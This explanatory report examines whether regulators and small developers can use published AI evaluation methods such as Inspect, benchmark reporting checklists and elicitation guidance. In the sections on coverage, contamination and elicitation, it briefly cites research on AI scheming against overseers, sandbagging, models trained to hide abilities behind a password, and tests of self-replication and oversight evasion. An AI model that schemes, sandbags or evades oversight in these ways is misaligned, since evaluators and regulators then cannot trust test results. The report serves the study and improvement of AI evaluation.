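# Whether regulators and smaller developers can use published AI evaluation methods

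## What evaluation methods are published and who is meant to use them

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can get it to do despite its safeguards. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) defines evaluation more broadly, as measuring and anticipating how AI systems behave and how they affect society, to inform decisions about their use. AI developers run evaluations before they release a model. Government institutes and independent organisations run them too, and many of these evaluators publish how they did it, including the questions and software they used. A published method is anything about an evaluation that outsiders can obtain. Many policies assume that regulators and smaller companies can use these methods.

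On 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (such as those behind chatbots), gained the power to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some of them concerned independent external evaluations of the models, and where the answers fall short the Office may evaluate a model itself. In the United States, California's law on frontier developers has been in force since January 2026, and the New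 York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An office with the right to evaluate a model still needs a method, and published methods are the cheapest place to start.

### What an evaluation consists of

Psychologists have a well-known test of whether a child understands that other people can be wrong about things. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the child says where Sally will look. The same test works on a language model. *Inspect*, a page by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, includes a version in its sample data. Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The question is where Hannah will look for it, and the right answer is the pantry, since she put it there.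 If the question were about Noah, the right answer would be the bucket.

An evaluator asks a model a hundred such questions, compares each reply with the expected answer and reports the share the model got right. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

Besides the questions, the evaluator needs to decide whether the model answers at once or reasons first, how many tries it gets, and whether "she'd go and check the pantry" counts as "pantry". In AISI's version, the model reasons step by step, answers, then criticises and revises its own answer. A model does the grading because the replies vary too much in wording for simple text matching. Changing any of these choices may change the score, even with the same model and questions. Agentic evaluations, in which the model uses tools over many steps to finish a task, involve more choices. They also need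 a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where the model can run commands without affecting anything outside it.

### Five kinds of published material

**Test items** are a benchmark's questions or tasks, usually with their answers. Reading them is the most direct way to find out what the benchmark asks, and anyone who has them can run them on any model. But public items may end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they have seen the test, a problem called contamination. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of ISED, the Canadian innovation ministry, Canada's AI Safety Institute concludes that only withholding a large proportion of the items reduces this risk substantially. It also advises against any public release of questions that spell out how to make weapons or conduct cyberattacks. People without privileged access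 therefore get stand-ins for the tests most directly relevant to catastrophic misuse. One of these, listed in UK AISI's *Inspect Evals* catalogue, is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Published items can also become unavailable. The same catalogue still lists a dataset of 12,500 competition mathematics problems, although a copyright notice from The Art of Problem Solving forced it offline.

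**Code** sends the questions to the model and marks its replies. The most widely discussed example is Inspect, which AISI open-sourced in May 2024. Its package page, UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026), lists the permissive MIT licence. Inspect is an evaluation framework, which is software that sends tasks to a model, records what it does and scores it. A test in Inspect has three parts. The dataset holds the sweater questions and their answers, the solver sets the steps by which the model arrives at a reply, and the scorer marks the reply. Because the parts are separate, an evaluator can change only the model or only the scorer.

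Inspect comes with only a few small example datasets. The ready-made tests are in a companion collection, Inspect Evals, which AISI built with the London organisation Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. In the November 2024 launch post, *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire stressed that agent benchmarks that had been slow and complex to set up would now run with a single command. By June 2026 AISI counted more than 200 evaluations in the collection. In Inspect Evals' *About the Register*, the maintainers count more than 120 implementations and more than 200 tasks. The last two numbers differ because one implementation can hold several tasks, such as the easy and challenge versions of a set of grade-school science questions.

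Someone who knows some Python can have a respectable benchmark running within an hour. They need access to a model, normally through a paid account with its provider, and a fairly ordinary computer. UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) recommends about 100 GB of free disk space and says most tests need half a gigabyte of memory, though a few need up to 32. Serious testing takes more infrastructure. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, which introduces a public guide to the institute's working methods, lists somewhere to run untrusted code, a way to manage and audit calls to model providers, and the computing power to host models. It says every team attempting serious evaluation builds these from scratch.

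Published code can also contain decisions that users miss. According to UK AISI's *Inspect* documentation, one of the standard graders uses the model under test to mark its own answers unless the user names another model. The tutorial names another, but a hurried user might not. Someone also has to check that the tests work. In the autumn of 2025, Inspect Evals' maintainers asked users for feedback and heard from six people at AISI and two at CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models and is part of the standards agency NIST. Arcadia Impact's funding proposal, *Inspect Evals*, reported the replies. It described users running their own quality checks because they did not trust the implementations, and tests that failed without anyone noticing. The proposal asked for money to fix these problems, so it had reason to dwell on them, but the complaints came from staff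 at two state institutes whose job is to test models. Since 8 May 2026, new tests have stayed in their authors' repositories, and Inspect Evals only lists them. The maintainers publish the results of most quality checks for users to weigh, but tests do not have to pass those checks to be listed.

**Written procedures** explain how to carry out a particular evaluation, including which items to use, how to word the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its replies. The methods section of a research paper is one example, and METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, publishes a standalone one. An organisation can use a good procedure to rebuild the test in its own software or to check what a developer claims to have done. The usual problem is missing detail. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025), an account of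 eight months spent maintaining Inspect Evals, reports that re-implemented tests fairly often fail to match the published score because the original authors left out details such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are.

**Guidance** is advice on evaluating in general, not on a particular test. The two most important documents are from 2026, and both are voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft that NIST published in January. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July, is the joint work of nine countries and the EU through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network gives some concrete advice on elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings until a model performs as well as it can. The Network also uses the term for adjustment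 that aims only at the level of ability relevant to the test's purpose. It warns evaluators never to tune on the items they will report, and suggests as a rule of thumb using 70–80% of items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.

But the Network chose not to cover how to build an evaluation, interpret the results or test safeguards. Its document refers readers elsewhere for agentic evaluations and for uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. It describes what an evaluator short of money should do first as an open question. NIST's draft goes further in one respect, with a section on analysing and reporting results.

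**Reported results** are the scores and findings that evaluators announce. They are free to read and need no engineer, so they are what most officials and buyers see, but they are easy to misread. The Canadian post gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, the range one would expect from repeating the test with similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scored 87 may be no better. A reader also needs to know the model version, the settings, the purpose of the test and any tie between tester and developer. Reported results cover only what the evaluators chose to test. Other evaluators can also use them to check their own setup. The Network tells evaluators to compare their first runs with the developer's published scores, since a large gap may mean that their provider is serving a degraded copy of the model.

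### The recipients

Burden and colleagues note that AI developers and regulators use evaluations to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, while companies adopting AI want to know whether it can take over a given task. They add that both groups call this work "capability evaluation".

Regulators with enforcement powers are public bodies that can demand information from AI companies or penalise them. The AI Office is the clearest case. New York is setting up another such regulator within its Department of Financial Services to administer the state's new law. A regulator may have to defend its finding against a company that knows the model far better, so a score that would satisfy a researcher may not be enough.

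State evaluation institutes test models, often without a regulator's powers. AISI and CAISI both write and use published methods, and they are the closest match to the user the tools were designed for. The work of regulators and institutes overlaps. The AI Office's safety unit contributes to the International Network's best-practice series alongside the institutes, and New York has paired its new regulator with a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced systems and help review companies' safety frameworks.

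Sector regulators supervise an industry, such as banking or medical devices, and encounter AI as one component of a product. A regulator of insulin pumps, for example, has little use for a general score on science questions. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that national authorities, rather than the AI Office, oversee most AI systems in the EU, and that the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products will not apply until August 2028.

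The important divide among companies is between those that train or adapt models and those that build products on someone else's. A small company that trains its own model can test it with the safeguards off, inspect every setting and retrain it if the result is bad. A company that builds on another's model usually reaches it over the internet and sees only what the provider chooses to show. It controls the application around the model, including the instructions, the documents the model can consult and the checks on its output. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, EU law obliges providers of general-purpose models to pass certain documentation to such companies, and the Commission has opened a channel where they can report suspected violations by those providers. In New York, buying an ordinary AI application does not by itself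 bring a business under the developer rules, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). For many of these firms, the reason to evaluate is that customers will notice if the product fails.

Publishers differ in whom they say their methods are for. The OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI lists start-ups, academics, AI developers and governments as users of *Inspect*. NIST wrote its draft mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI, and the Network wrote for third-party evaluators, who test models they did not develop. Both expect buyers and officials to benefit, mainly by reading better reports. A regulator without engineers or a company with one developer is very different from the readers NIST and the Network had in mind.

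### Four levels of use

"Usable" can mean very different things, so this section distinguishes four levels. For example, a six-person firm might sell care homes an assistant for shift handovers, built on a large company's model. The firm worries that the assistant will forget that the night nurse was at home when the day staff moved a resident's medicine, and so doesn't know it was moved. This is the sweater problem with higher stakes, and the firm finds the published test for it.

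1. **Run it.** The firm installs the software, connects its model account and gets a score.
2. **Get the same result as the authors.** The firm tests a model the authors also tested and compares. Inspect Evals' maintainers treat a deviation of up to 5% from the original result as a match, and investigate anything larger. A mismatch may come from a missing setting, a bug or a changed model.
3. **Tell what the result means for the system at hand.** The model got 83 of 100 sweater questions right. Care homes use the assistant, with its own instructions and with handover notes full of abbreviations. Whether the score carries over is a question of validity: whether a test measures what it is said to measure, and whether its result holds outside the test. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) observes that a large share of evaluation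 research has looked at models, while people meet AI through the applications built on them.
4. **Act on it.** The firm releases the product, switches to another model or makes a nurse confirm every note about medicine. A regulator at this level orders a correction, or decides that it has no grounds to. Either one needs to know beforehand what score would change its mind. France's evaluation institute starts its advice to evaluators with limited resources from that point, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises it: settle which decision the work will inform, and for whom, before testing anything.

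A recipient doesn't have to go through these in order. The AI Office can read a developer's report, judge what it means and act on it without running any tests, and the care-home firm can rely on scores that others publish. Any mistakes made in running the tests then carry over into the recipient's conclusions, and the recipient has only the report to check for them.

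## When a published method helps the people who receive it

Publishing an evaluation method does little for a regulator or a small company unless five conditions hold. The method must be complete enough for a reader to carry out, cover what the recipient wants to know, and keep working after the developers of the tested models have seen it. The recipient must have the skill to apply the method and be able to do something with the result. If one of these conditions fails, publication may still help researchers.

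### Completeness

After a laboratory in Quebec built a new kind of gas laser, others tried to copy it. *The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins, is the original study of how they learned to do so. Everyone who worked only from written articles failed. In a Physics Today interview, *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins recalled that these people had something on the bench that looked like a laser but wouldn't lase. The laser needed a very short lead between a large capacitor and the top electrode, because a long one has too much inductance. People who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor up close to the electrode. People with only a circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, as anyone would, and the lead came out too long.

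The diagram was correct, but nobody had written down the length of the wire because few people understood that it mattered. Sociologists call this tacit knowledge, meaning unwritten knowledge that passes between people who work together.

Software avoids much of this problem. If the physicists could have copied the Quebec laser exactly, they would have copied the short wire too, without knowing why it was short. Someone who downloads an evaluation written in Inspect gets an exact copy, including the grading instructions and the order of the steps, even if the author never thought to mention them.

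But the code is only part of an evaluation. The model usually runs on a provider's servers, the user chooses some settings when running the evaluation, and most officials see only a score in a report. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce the result, such as the temperature or the prompt template. The system gathers its data automatically, so it may miss a setting given in an appendix, though a busy official would probably miss it too.

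Several groups have tried to define what a complete report contains. According to the Canadian post on ISED's website, evaluators should report more than the model version and the purpose of the test. If a model did the grading, they should give its version and instructions and say how far humans checked its grades. They should say which languages the questions are in and when they were written, since the answer to a question about the current prime minister of Canada can change. They should also say whether the test simulates a user who asks once or one who asks in hundreds of different ways until the model complies, because a model can look safe on the first kind of test and fail the second.

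In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned similar advice into a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups, covering topics including the threat the test is relevant to, grading, elicitation, and how the company interpreted the result. They developed it with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The checklist rates only the reporting, so a bad test with a thorough write-up would score well.

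*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) then applied the checklist to three company reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seven of the criteria went unmet in all three reports. None gave a sample question, full details of elicitation, or a finding that would have overturned its conclusion. All three companies used a version of the same virology test, but Google gave confidence intervals without human experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave experts' scores without confidence intervals. The reports predate the checklist, and companies may have improved since. But Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed of their time, so the typical report was probably worse.

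Regulators especially need to know whether a company tested a model with its safeguards on or off. A test with the safeguards off estimates the harm if someone steals the model or gets around its protections, while a test with them on estimates whether the protections work. A regulator deciding whether a company may release a model's weights for anyone to download needs the result with safeguards off, and an unlabelled score could be either. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that Meta published a single sentence on whether Llama 3.1 helps people make chemical or biological weapons, and did not say whether the safeguards were on during any testing.

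### Coverage

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It also lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities (things a model tends to do) that developers should consider when they assess those risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked how far popular public benchmarks cover that list. The researchers chose five benchmarks from those that five large developers cited in public documents, and added a newer exam written by experts, for a total of 194,955 questions. Human experts labelled a sample of 597. The researchers then tried three language models on the sample and used the one that agreed best with the experts to label all the questions.

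The labels were concentrated in a few categories. The model labeled 104,640 questions as testing the tendency to hallucinate, or state false things as fact. It labeled 31 as testing offensive cyber capabilities, 17 as testing CBRN and five as testing autonomy. Five categories had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion with other AI systems, and conflict or poor coordination with them.

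The large numbers are less informative than they seem. Most of the hallucination questions come from an ordinary knowledge exam, and they count because a wrong answer is a false statement. The zeros are more reliable, since a few labelling errors would hardly change them, but they depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. A commonsense quiz isn't meant to test whether a model can hide from its overseers. Prandi and colleagues reply that these were the benchmarks companies cited in public, and that confidential testing by outside organisations doesn't count towards public accountability. That is a fair defence, but it limits their finding to the public evidence in 2025, and other tests may have existed.

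By 2026, at least three of the five empty categories had public tests. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks. Six deal mainly with autonomy and control, including one with 86 tasks on whether a model can copy itself to other computers, and others on avoiding oversight and resisting shutdown. Nine deal with groups of agents, and several of those test for collusion. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) assembles 19 public benchmarks that touch all four of the Code's risks.

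A category can have a test and still be poorly covered. All 15 benchmarks on control and on groups of agents run in sandboxes, and Li and colleagues found none in the catalogue whose main subject was robustness. Results can also depend on small details. In one of the studies they describe, removing a single tool from the agent cut the rate of scheming, or covertly working against its overseers, from 59% to 3%. Li and colleagues also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models similarly. Some disagreement is natural because the four cover three kinds of risk, but a regulator still can't take a good score on one as evidence about the others. A review of research on loss of control, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), found converging support for some of the relevant properties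 and mixed evidence for others, and called for better evaluations.

Recipients often have to work out for themselves what a test leaves out. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for known risks that their designers defined in advance. Only 34% specify which risks they do not cover.

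### Skill

Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argued in *Absorptive Capacity* that what a firm already knows largely determines whether it profits from other people's research, even when its competitors can read the same journals. They defined absorptive capacity as the ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and use it. As one illustration, they cited research in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students for whom LISP was the first language, partly because they better understood programming concepts.

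Cohen and Levinthal argue that a short course won't build absorptive capacity, because people need a good deal of practice before they can apply a skill to new problems. Hiring one expert may not build it either. Such a person, whom they called a gatekeeper, can follow outside developments and translate them for colleagues, but the colleagues still need enough background to understand the translation. A regulator of insulin pumps could hire someone who runs AI evaluations very well, but the pump specialists would have to tell that person which errors could hurt a patient, and then understand the results.

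Cohen and Levinthal were writing about companies and innovation, so extending their idea to public bodies is an analogy. It seems a reasonable one, because their account of how people learn doesn't depend on profit. They also argued that firms acquire absorptive capacity largely as a by-product of doing their own research. If the same is true of evaluation, a regulator that only reads other people's reports and never runs a test may not become good at judging them. This is a problem for governments that hope to save money by reading reports instead of testing. Capacity also builds on itself, so a late start can be hard to make up.

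The skill a recipient needs depends on what they are trying to do. Published software has greatly reduced the skill needed to run a standard benchmark and get a score, which is the lowest of the four levels of use. It has done much less to reduce the skill needed to decide what the score means for a particular product. In the care-home firm, the programmer can run the sweater test, but a former nurse is more likely to know which facts tend to go missing from a handover note, so each would have to learn some of the other's job.

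### What happens to a test after publication

A test may work less well once it is published, because the model may have been trained on it. Some evaluators put unusual strings in their published data so that they can later check whether a model was trained on it. ISED warns in its post that this only helps with detection, since it is very hard to keep public text out of training data. Removing the released questions from the training data doesn't solve the problem, because a developer can also use them to generate new practice questions.

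Some developers openly train on tests. Prandi and colleagues note that OpenAI included data from two well-known mathematics benchmarks in GPT-4's training. McCaslin and colleagues describe cases where companies tried several variants of a model and tuned to particular benchmarks, and they worry the same could happen with safety tests.

Contamination can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, depending on the test. If a model has already seen the questions in a test of hazardous knowledge, its score goes up and it looks more dangerous. It looks safer if it has already seen the requests in a test of whether it refuses to help criminals. A regulator has more reason to worry about the second case, since the developer gains from the error. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The 2026 review of loss-of-control research treats this as a real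 concern for safety tests.

Emmerson and colleagues handled contamination by running the published questions but excluding those results from their totals. They based the scores on reworded versions and on simulated workplace scenarios built around the same request. This is a practical way to refresh a public test, but when a human rater compared a sample of the new versions with the originals, only 83% still tested the same harm. Questions about manipulation were the least likely to do so.

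Tests can also become saturated as models improve. Every model then scores near the top of what the test allows, and the scores no longer show which model is better. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one right answer from a list, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to find all the right answers. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have been saturated. An official who saw only OpenAI's figures might have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at solving problems in virology laboratories.

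### Publishing or withholding

A fuller description lets more people use a test, but it also gives developers more to train on and malicious readers more to learn from. ISED's post proposes different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments and evaluation networks, and for the developer of the tested model. For a dataset about weapons, the public would get an account of how the evaluators made and checked it, perhaps with invented examples. Methods for breaking a model's safeguards would go privately to its developer or to a state institute. With ordinary tests, evaluators would keep some questions private. If a model did much better on the public questions than on equally hard private ones, it had probably been trained on the public ones.

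McCaslin and colleagues recommend something similar for company reports. A company would leave sensitive details out of its report, show them to an independent body such as a state evaluation institute, and include a statement from that body.

Withholding the most dangerous material seems right. A set of accurate questions and answers about making a weapon is part of a manual, and a small developer's convenience can't justify publishing it. But withholding a test makes recipients depend on whoever holds it. Suppose a company downloads an open model and trains it further on chemistry papers. No published score describes the model it now has. If the relevant test is private, the company has to ask the holder to run it, and the holder may be slow, charge, or refuse. A statement from an independent body doesn't help, because it covers a test of a different model.

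Private tests are also harder to correct because fewer people can look for mistakes in them. Users of Inspect Evals found tests that had failed without anyone noticing, even though anyone could read their code. There is no reason to think private tests have fewer mistakes.

ISED's post names the member institutes of the International Network as suitable to receive sensitive findings and keep private test sets. The Canadian institute is a member, so it has an interest in the arrangement, though it's hard to think of better candidates. The list doesn't include six-person firms. A sector regulator or state government might qualify as a trusted body, but someone would have to vet it first.

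Publishers could resolve some of the disagreement by releasing slightly more than they do now. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included results from a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. Reed and colleagues point out that a reader can't tell whether those questions require recalling facts or planning. Publishing one sample question, with the dangerous parts blacked out, would do much to clarify this while keeping the other 32 secret.

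### Acting on the result

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argue in their 2007 book *Full Disclosure* that disclosure changes behaviour when people get the information as they are making a decision, in a form they can use. One of their examples is Los Angeles, where restaurants display the letter grades they receive from hygiene inspectors. A diner who sees a B can understand it without training and choose another restaurant.

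Evaluation scores are harder to use. Emmerson and colleagues put theirs on a public dashboard with letter grades and let 21 people explore it. Twenty said they understood what the scores meant, but only ten said they understood what the scores do not represent. The convenience sample was small, and people rated their own understanding, so the number who actually understood could well be lower.

A regulator also needs to know which score would justify stepping in. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise governments and companies to build a margin of safety into these thresholds and to compare the risk with a suitable baseline, such as what people could already do without the model. They also warn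 that a model's capability is an imperfect measure of its risk. Most safety benchmarks do little to help a regulator tell the two apart. Of the 210 benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% measure safety only as a pass rate, and only 36 distinguish between more and less serious harms.

Yu and colleagues give an example of what a pass rate can leave out. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests in a test about self-harm and 95.1% in a test about hateful content. But people ask for hateful content more often, and when Yu and colleagues allowed for that, they estimated that the model would give a bad answer about once in 100,000 queries for self-harm and seven times in 100,000 for hateful content. A regulator who knew only the pass rates wouldn't see the sevenfold gap, and would still have to judge which kind of bad answer did more damage.

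The most serious mistake a recipient can make is to treat a passed test as proof of safety. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains the assumptions behind that inference. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design safer stand-in tasks, try to get the model to do them, and conclude that it is not dangerous if it fails. The conclusion holds only if they thought of every route to harm, the model could not cause the harm without being able to do the stand-in task, and they got the model's best performance out of it. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions for human misuse of a model, but see no way at present to justify them for a model acting on its own. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want development to stop where developers can't justify the assumptions, but a reader can accept their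 analysis of the tests without accepting that remedy.

Published tests help a regulator more when they find a problem than when they don't. If a model breaks into a computer during a test, there is little doubt that it can. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have given it the wrong tools. Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish and justify each of their assumptions, and that outside experts review them. This could suit an office with few engineers, since asking a company why it believes a test task is a good stand-in for the real one takes no computing power.

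The same habit is useful to a small firm. If the firm relies on its care-home assistant's good results on the sweater questions, it is assuming that a model that can keep track of what Noah knows can also keep track of what the night nurse knows. It can check this by writing twenty handover notes of its own, abbreviations included, and seeing whether the assistant gets them right.

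## The steps from a published method to a usable result

Suppose the public body that inspects care homes hires its first engineer. Many homes now use AI assistants for shift handovers, and most of the assistants run on the same company's model. The inspectors want to know whether that model can keep track of which staff know what. The engineer finds a public benchmark of 200 questions like the one about the sweater, but harder, with more people coming and going. Her managers agree that if the model gets fewer than half of them right, they will require the homes to have a nurse confirm every handover note about medicine.

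She works from the best-practice document that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published in July 2026. It is meant for people in roughly her position, who take an existing test, run it on a model and use software or another model to grade the answers. It follows the order of the work, from stating an objective to reading the logs.

### The objective and the benchmark

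The Network wants evaluators to decide why they are testing before they choose a test, because the purpose affects everything from the choice of benchmark to how they report the score. Next they define the construct, the specific ability they want to measure. The definition should be precise, list what it leaves out and separate any component skills. The engineer's first attempt, "understands handover notes", does none of this. A model can misread a note because it loses track of who was in the room, or because it doesn't know that "nocte" on a prescription means at night, and a test that mixes these skills can't show which one failed. She decides to exclude abbreviations and test whether the model can read a short account in plain English of who was present when something changed and state what each person believes.

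She had to answer the questions in the published guidance herself. Only someone who has worked in a care home could tell her whether abbreviations cause more trouble than absent colleagues. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a CAISI research blog post by Keller, Steed and Bergman, lists the choice of measurement targets and metrics among the field's open questions. It also points out that people often claim more than they measured, for example by presenting accuracy on maths problems as mathematical reasoning.

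To choose a benchmark, an evaluator looks through the public ones, starting with toolkits such as Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot. For each candidate, she writes down what it claims to measure and whether it directly measures what she wants to know about, measures something related, or predicts a later outcome. She checks that the questions are neither too easy nor too hard for the models, that there are enough of them, and that the models are unlikely to have been trained on them. She also looks for a human score, because without one it's hard to say whether 10% is good or bad.

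The Network advises reading the questions too, where possible. Answer keys contain mistakes, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives an example from τ-bench, a test in which AI agents handle customer-service requests. The key was wrong for some tasks, so agents that had confidently solved them were marked wrong and looked overconfident. When the researchers kept only tasks with verified answers, nearly every agent scored better on predicting its own failures.

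Reading the questions also shows her what the format misses. The Network warns that automatic grading encourages evaluators to test abilities that a machine can easily mark. Software can check whether the model answered "pantry", but not whether a tired nurse would have spotted the mistake, which matters just as much to the residents.

### The protocol

The next step is the protocol, the written procedure for the whole test. The Network's three principles for designing one are that results should be comparable across models, conditions should resemble real use, and the cost should fit the budget.

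These principles can conflict. Even if the engineer gives every model the same prompt, the comparison may be unfair because the prompt may suit one model better than another. If she copies the instructions from a real handover product, she learns more about how the model would perform in care homes but less about how it compares with its rivals. The Network recommends keeping the grading identical in every case and choosing how far to standardise the prompts and settings based on the purpose of the evaluation. If another model does the grading, she should check a representative sample of its marks against a human's.

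Some settings change a score without anyone noticing. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make replies fully repeatable, partly because providers process requests in batches. Two providers of the same model may set different limits on how much text it can take in, or one may serve a compressed copy. The Network asks evaluators to record these details, and several institutes have run joint tests to measure how much they affect scores.

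How the engineer combines repeated answers matters even more. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, and she asks each question three times. She gets a score of about 60% if she averages all the replies, about 65% if she passes a question when at least two replies are right, and about 94% if she passes it when any reply is right. The Network leaves her to choose the method that fits her purpose and to document it. A nurse asks the assistant once, so the average is the right figure for care homes. A criminal looking for dangerous instructions can ask repeatedly, so the 94% is closer to what a security agency needs, as long as the criminal can recognise the right answer.

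The Princeton University researchers want NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement, whereas its draft guidance presents them mainly as a trade-off between cost and certainty. If an agent that succeeds 70% of the time always fails on the same tasks, its users can work around those tasks, but they can't if it fails on different tasks each time. The researchers ran each task five times on 14 leading models. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, while reliability improved only marginally. They call the findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks.

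### Elicitation

A model often does worse than it could because of how it was asked, and elicitation means correcting for that. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the main techniques. Evaluators can prompt the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, or have it write several answers and pick the best. They can also use software called a scaffold to lead the model through rounds of attempts and revisions, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. According to research that AISI cites, such techniques can improve performance about as much as five to twenty times more computing power in training.

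How much elicitation to do depends on which users the evaluator has in mind. AISI varies elicitation to represent attackers with different skills, expertise and computing power, because a well-funded team can get more out of a model than a small group with one laptop. The inspectorate is concerned with ordinary products, so the engineer should improve the prompt until it is about as good as one a competent vendor would write, and then stop. She might blame the model for a poor prompt if she stopped earlier, while weeks of further work would mean she was measuring an assistant that no care home can buy.

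Published instructions help least with elicitation. AISI calls it "part science, part craft" and reports that current methods transfer poorly between models and tasks, so a prompt that worked well on last year's model may not suit this one. AISI has published a checklist that covers baselines, pilot studies and how to detect obvious failures, but it relies on a working group of its own staff for the more intuitive parts. The engineer can download the checklist, but she has no such colleagues, a problem Collins's physicists also had with their lasers.

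The Network is much more concrete about data. It splits the questions into three sets that don't overlap, with two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. The evaluator first works through the exploratory set by hand to see how the model behaves. She then compares prompts and settings on the tuning set, and doesn't look at the evaluation set until she has finished tuning. With 200 questions, the engineer takes 5 for exploration, 150 for tuning and 45 for evaluation.

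The engineer uses three-quarters of the benchmark for preparation because reusing questions gives misleading scores, partly through luck. Suppose she tries ten prompts on the same 45 questions, and under each prompt the model really has a 50% chance on every question. Scores on 45 questions typically differ from the true figure by about 7 points, so the best of ten independent scores would average about 61%. If she reported that score, a borderline model would appear to pass comfortably, even though she had done nothing dishonest. In practice the inflation would usually be smaller, because different prompts' scores on the same questions tend to rise and fall together.

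The other reason is that she would get to know the questions. If the model keeps failing on stories in which someone comes back into the room, she will add a line to the prompt about people who return. That is a real improvement if such stories are common in care homes, but the gain won't carry over if they are common only in her 45 questions. A separate evaluation set protects her against both errors. The Network calls tuning on the reported questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

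An evaluator will see new failures when she runs the evaluation set, and she has to decide which ones to correct. METR (2024) distinguishes spurious failures from real bottlenecks. A spurious failure, such as a refusal, hides an ability the model has. Evaluators may count the run as a success, patch the individual failure, or fix the cause and rerun the question. They try to reduce real bottlenecks during tuning but don't correct any that appear in the final test. Telling the two apart can take considerable judgement.

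Nobody can be sure that they have brought out everything a model can do. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers tested the techniques on models they had trained to hide certain abilities unless the user gave a password. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability, but steering, which changes a model's internal activity directly, did not. This is encouraging for the engineer, who can change a commercial model's prompt but can't access its internals. But unlike her, the researchers already knew what the models could do, so they could tell when they had recovered the full ability.

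### What 45 questions can settle

The model gets 27 of the 45 questions right, or 60%. That is above the inspectorate's 50% threshold, so a manager in a hurry might end the review there.

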